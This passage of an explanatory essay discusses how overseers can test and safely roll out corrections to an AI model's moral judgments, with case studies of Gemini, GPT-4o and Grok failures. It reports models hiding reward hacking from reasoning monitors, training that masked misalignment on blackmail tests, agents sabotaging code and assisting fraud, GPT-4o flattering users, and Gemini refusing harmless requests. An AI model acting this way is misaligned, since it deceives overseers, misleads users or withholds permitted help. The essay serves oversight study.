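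### Whether there is a principle to find

GenEth and reflective equilibrium are both methods for finding a principle behind the verdicts, but the philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks there may not be one. His view, particularism, is that no finite set of principles captures morality and that good moral judgment does not need such a set. The main argument is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. If the truth would distress somebody, that is normally a reason not to tell them. But suppose a driver who left an injured cyclist by the roadside later asks how she is. The fact that the truth would distress him may be a reason to tell him, since he ought to be distressed.

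If Dancy is right, the reason model and GenEth share a flaw, because both assume that a factor always favours the same side. An overseer could respond by splitting distress into deserved and undeserved distress, but Dancy would expect the new factors to have exceptions too. A corrected verdict would then be good evidence only about very similar cases, and overseers would have to examine each new case afresh. Brophy draws the milder lesson that any rules governing a model should carry weight but stay open to revision.

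Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to particularists with an argument about learning. Children learn the words "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways that other people mostly understand and often agree with. The three philosophers concluded that right acts must share a pattern that a learner can pick up, because otherwise no number of examples would help with a new case.

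Particularists can answer that people recognize many things they can't define, such as a family resemblance or a joke. But a resemblance that people can learn to recognize is still a pattern, so particularists who give this answer concede most of what Jackson, Pettit and Smith want, though not that anyone could write the pattern down in a usable form. Delphi, for example, could hardly have judged most new examples correctly without a pattern in its training data, yet nobody wrote that pattern down.

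Marcello Guarini tested particularism more directly with a small neural network. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the network classified acts of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable, given their motives and consequences. Guarini concluded that a system might classify cases without using explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case they had got wrong. If so, particularism is least convincing about correcting mistakes, which is what concerns overseers. However, one small network and a handful of dilemmas are weak evidence.

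Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, overseers can't learn from their argument how many examples a learner needs. A few corrections always fit more than one pattern, as the verdict on the cancer lie fitted all three repairs to the assistant's premises. Condemning fifty lies by doctors and mechanics would fit both "never state a falsehood" and "never deceive people about a decision that is theirs to make". A single verdict on lying to the murderer at the door would distinguish these two principles, so overseers who correct by cases should look for cases where the likely principles conflict.

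## Testing a correction and limiting the harm it can do

After a correction, cases that bring two principles into conflict also help overseers find out which one the assistant has learned. A full test needs other cases too, since a correction can go wrong in ways unrelated to either principle. The hospital could sort its test cases into five groups.

| Group | Example | Right answer | What a failure suggests |
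|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The corrected case | The doctor tells the patient that her cancer is an inflammation | Disapprove | The correction did not take hold |
| 2. Rewordings | A nurse asks about the same lie in Spanish | Disapprove | The assistant learned a form of words |
| 3. Morally similar cases in other settings | The mechanic says that worn brakes are sound | Disapprove | Missed errors |
| 4. Superficially similar cases where the old verdict was right | The doctor reports an inflammation that the biopsy did find | Approve | Side effects close to the correction |
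| 5. Unrelated cases | Drug doses, a villain's dialogue, a billing program | As good as before | Side effects far from the correction |

An assistant that has learned to object to everything would pass the first three groups, so overseers who stop there could mistake a serious new fault for a success. If the assistant passes the first two groups and fails the third, it has probably learned about this one lie and little else. If it passes the third and fails the fourth, it has learned something too broad, perhaps that reassuring news is always suspect. Failures in the fifth group may indicate emergent misalignment or just forgetting.

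The overseers should run the whole test both before and after the correction. Otherwise they can't tell a side effect from a mistake the assistant was already making. They should also write down the right answers in advance, because a tester who has just seen the assistant object to an honest diagnosis can easily think of a reason it was right to be careful. Some cases, such as that of the widower who doesn't know about his wife's affair, have no agreed answer. For these, the overseers can only record whether the verdict changed and have somebody read the new one.

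### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the assistant shows no side effects in 300 tests from the last two groups. If the tests are independent and the true rate of side effects is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.01. At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 10,000 wrong verdicts in a million decisions.

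The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the hospital can't learn that from 300 tests. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean tests the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so it would take about 3,000 clean tests to bring that limit down to 0.1% and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

This makes a patch's side effects harder to find than those of a principle revision. In the invented example with 1,000 cases, the patch made 2 right verdicts wrong and the revision made 95 wrong. At those rates, a random sample of 300 decisions would have about a 55% chance (0.998³⁰⁰) of missing all of the patch's side effects and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing all of the revision's.

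The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. If the hospital words each of 30 cases in ten ways, and the ten versions always succeed or fail together, it has only 30 independent tests. If it finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of decision the hospital sampled. A random sample of a hospital's questions will hardly ever include a murderer at the door. The overseers have to deliberately add rare, severe cases to the test, and the assistant's accuracy on those cases isn't an estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use.

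Small samples also make it hard to estimate how many errors a correction misses. If the assistant gives the right verdict on 14 of 20 lies in new settings, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If it gets 17 right after a different correction, the range is 62% to 97%, so 20 cases are too few to tell which correction works better.

Finally, a language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Suppose the old assistant judges the same 1,000 cases twice and, by chance, gets 15 wrong the second time that it got right the first. Finding 18 such changes after the correction would not show that the correction caused any of them.

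### When a correction spoils its own test

A test is useful because a few cases stand for many others. Once an assistant has been trained on those cases, its results on them no longer show how it does on the rest. Suppose the hospital's assistant gets 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, and a test made up of 100 of the 1,000 contains 6 of the errors. If the overseers patch exactly those 6, the assistant will get a perfect score, although 54 errors remain in the other 900 cases. The test was more informative before the correction, when it correctly showed that about 6% of verdicts were wrong.

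Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations like those in their blackmail tests. The model then misbehaved less on those tests but no less on a separate automated audit, so the training had mainly made misalignment harder to detect.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published a year after the original blackmail tests, described four further failures in leading models working as autonomous agents, which sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. A developer that had only repeated the blackmail scenario would have missed all four. The hospital should likewise keep some cases out of the training data, and ask people who haven't seen that data to write new cases after each correction.

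Developers can also spoil a source of evidence by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

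The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting hacking-related terms, fell by 61% during training, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

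In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the original penalty taught the model not to mention them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as the model got better at finding them.

The hospital could make the same mistake by penalizing any reasoning that mentions sparing a patient distress. The assistant might keep recommending the lie but cite respect for the family instead. Google avoids penalizing its models' written reasoning, and overseers who want to use that reasoning as evidence have good reason to do the same. Training a model on well-reasoned examples carries a milder form of the risk, since the model may learn to write good reasons for verdicts it reached in some other way.

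### Gemini's pictures of people

Three public mistakes show what happens when a flawed correction passes its developer's tests. In the first, Google added an image generator to its Gemini app in February 2024, and within weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures it had made.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explains that Google tuned the generator to show a range of people because a user who asks for football players, or for somebody walking a dog, may not want pictures of people of only one ethnicity. This was more like revising a principle than making a patch, because one general aim affected every request for pictures of people. But the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a certain kind of person or a historical setting.

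Raghavan also reports that, over time, the model became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. He doesn't explain how this happened, or whether the tuning involved retraining the model or giving it new instructions.

According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the pictures went viral, and Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people that Thursday. The pause blocked all pictures of people, including accurate ones, because Google switched the feature off instead of restoring an earlier version. Google promised extensive testing before turning it back on.

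The fourth group in the hospital's test is meant to find errors like these. A similar group for the image generator would have included "a white veterinarian with a dog", Raghavan's own example of a request that should get exactly what it describes. Google would probably have needed only a handful of such requests to find the error.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a training reward for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up.

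This update fits neither kind of correction well. OpenAI made several small adjustments, as in patching, but the new reward changed how training judged answers on every subject, which is closer to revising a principle. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of the company's first post about the problem, attributes the flattery to excessive attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

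Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose training favours whichever answer scores higher, and an honest answer leads a flattering one by 5 points. Three changes each give the flattering answer 2 more points. With any one of them, the honest answer still leads by 3, so a developer who tests the changes separately will see no difference in the model's behaviour. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 1, so training favours it.

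OpenAI tested the combined update, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured flattery, even though its Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company launched anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was poor evidence of whether the model was flattering them, because people often like flattery. The hospital would have the same problem if it asked families to rate its assistant, since the son would have been delighted with the lie.

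The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Accounts agree that xAI had recently changed Grok's instructions, but they differ on what caused the posts.

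According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in full on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, a change to the software around Grok accidentally added old instructions to its prompt on the night of July 7. xAI tested removing parts of them and blamed three instructions for Grok echoing extremist posts instead of declining to answer them. The instructions were to not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging.

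Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traces the behaviour to an instruction that xAI had openly added the weekend before, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. PolitiFact blames Grok's training material as well as its instructions. In Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, the computer scientist Talia Ringer suggests that xAI was quietly trying out a new model, which would probably need retraining. The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's explanation "easily falsified", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

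Michigan Public's account implies that xAI deliberately revised a principle and the change had a larger effect than it wanted, while xAI's implies that the company brought back an old principle by mistake. Both accounts concern general instructions that applied to every post Grok answered. xAI's version also shows why testing a model by itself isn't enough. The company says it tests each new model and its accompanying instructions, but the added lines came from other software.

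Users and xAI staff noticed the posts within hours. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X on the afternoon of July 8, by its own account about 16 hours after the change. It then deleted the old instructions and tested the repaired system, in part by simulating the threads that had set off the offensive replies. Those simulations belong to the first group of the hospital's test, so they are good evidence that the same threads would no longer set off offensive replies, but not that other threads wouldn't.

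The *New York Times* tested more widely how xAI's successive instructions changed Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions in force at different times. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, as Musk wanted. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A general instruction had shifted many verdicts in the direction xAI was trying to avoid. xAI could have run a test like this in an afternoon before each change.

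### Scattered errors and shared errors

Patches tend to leave scattered errors. Each error may be rare, but the errors accumulate, and patches can interact, as OpenAI's changes apparently did. Twenty patches make 190 pairs, and three patches can do damage together even if no two of them would. A hospital that tests each patch when it adds it will therefore not have tested most of the combinations that matter.

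A wrong principle produces errors in the same direction wherever it applies. Human advisers in different places hold different principles, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals face the same hard question, and each has its own adviser with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 10 hospitals will get bad advice, and almost certainly fewer than 100. If they all use copies of one assistant with a 1% chance of being wrong, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice.

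Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two independent advisers are each wrong 1% of the time, both will be wrong about the same patient once in 10,000 cases. A doctor who consults two copies of the same assistant gets no such protection. Copies of a patched model also share their faults, but a faulty patch usually affects fewer kinds of case than a faulty principle.

A faulty principle can lead to a huge number of wrong answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, all with one default personality. If each of them asked one question a week that a faulty principle affected, and the model got 1% of those wrong, it would give 5 million wrong answers a week.

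People can criticize a written principle before anyone trains a model on it. Anybody who reads "never state a falsehood" can think of the murderer at the door who asks where his victim is hiding. The side effects of a patch are harder to foresee, because they depend on which cases the model treats as alike. But people can read a principle and still fail to allow for its exceptions. Google's aim of showing a range of people was easy to understand, and its exceptions were easy to imagine, but the tuning left them out.

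Errors that follow a pattern are also easier to notice after they happen. A few strange pictures from Gemini might have passed for ordinary glitches, but a series with the same fault could not. By contrast, a hospital whose assistant makes two unrelated mistakes in every thousand verdicts may never connect them with a patch made months earlier.

However, people notice a pattern only if they can see that the answers are wrong. Users could easily see that Gemini's historical pictures were inaccurate, but many people who tried the new GPT-4o enjoyed the flattery. The hospital's original mistake is even harder to see, because a patient who believes she has an inflammation has no reason to complain, and her son has good reason to keep quiet. If the hospital adopted a principle that permitted comforting lies, the assistant could apply it to thousands of patients before anyone objected.

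### What a rollback cannot undo

A mistaken correction matters less, at least for the model itself, because developers can restore any previous version they have saved. This works even if the correction has become so entrenched that further training would struggle to remove it. Changing a prompt is faster still, as the programmer Lucas Hansen pointed out to Fortune (2025).

But overseers can't roll back a mistake until they have noticed it. The harm up to then depends on how many wrong verdicts the assistant gives each day and for how many days. Suppose a hospital network makes 10,000 decisions a day with the assistant's help. At the rates in the invented example, the patch would cause 20 new errors a day and the principle revision 950. If the network reverses the revision after three days, the revision will have caused 2,850 errors. The patch would take 143 days to cause more than that,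 but if nobody notices its side effects for two years, it will have caused 14,600.

A rollback also restores the old mistakes. When OpenAI went back to the earlier GPT-4o, users lost whatever good the update had done along with the flattery. If the hospital restores its assistant from before the correction, the assistant will again approve of lying to patients with cancer. A rollback undoes even more when patches have piled up. If the hospital finds that the third of twenty patches was a mistake, it usually can't remove only that one from the weights. It has to return to the version before the third patch and redo the seventeen later patches, which may not interact as they did the first time.

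Restoring a model's old weights doesn't undo the consequences of its mistakes. If a woman declined treatment because of a false diagnosis, she has still lost months of care after the hospital reloads the earlier version. Wrong answers can also affect later models. Grok 4 came out the day after xAI disabled Grok's replies. According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it didn't have one, and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed for the original posts, but the new model could still read about those posts online. The company responded by changing the prompt again.

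### Releasing a correction in stages

If overseers can't be sure of finding every error in advance, they can still limit how many people the errors affect. They might begin by running the corrected assistant on real questions without showing users its answers, and comparing those answers with the old version's. In the invented example, the patch changes 12 verdicts in every 1,000 (10 for the better and 2 for the worse), and the principle revision changes 150. At 10,000 decisions a day, reviewers would have 120 changed verdicts to read each day for the patch and 1,500 for the revision, so they would probably have to sample the revision's. This comparison is a good way to find side effects, but it can't find errors the correction missed, because both versions give the same wrong verdict on those.

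The hospital could next let the corrected assistant handle 1% of decisions, or 100 a day. In three days, the principle revision would then cause about 28 new errors instead of 2,850. But a small release also provides less evidence. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 300 decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. The hospital would need a month without errors at this level to lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

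Staged release depends on measuring the right thing. OpenAI first tried the new GPT-4o on a small number of users, and the results encouraged it to go ahead. Afterwards it promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. In the hospital's case, doctors who have read the biopsy report would be better judges of the assistant's honesty than the families it advises.

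The stages also have to cover every change that can affect verdicts. xAI (2026) now lists events that may lead it to re-evaluate a model, including the release of an updated version and a serious incident. The list also includes changes in how xAI's systems use a model, if they materially increase the risk, but it doesn't specifically name new instructions. The trouble in July 2025 began with instructions, and the posts were already public by the time it counted as a serious incident.

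For the most serious errors, even a slow release may not be enough. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant wrongly advises withholding a diagnosis less than once in 10,000 such cases, the hospital would need about 30,000 tests without a mistake, and it may not see that many cases in a decade. The hospital can instead limit the harm a mistake does. The assistant might be allowed to help with a villain's dialogue immediately after a correction, while a second doctor must approve any advice to withhold a diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

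Such a limit guards against errors nobody thought to test for, because it depends on how bad the outcome could be, not on what caused the mistake. But it takes up doctors' time, and a doctor who has approved the assistant's advice a hundred times in a row may stop reading it carefully. The hospital should therefore reserve these checks for decisions it can't reverse.
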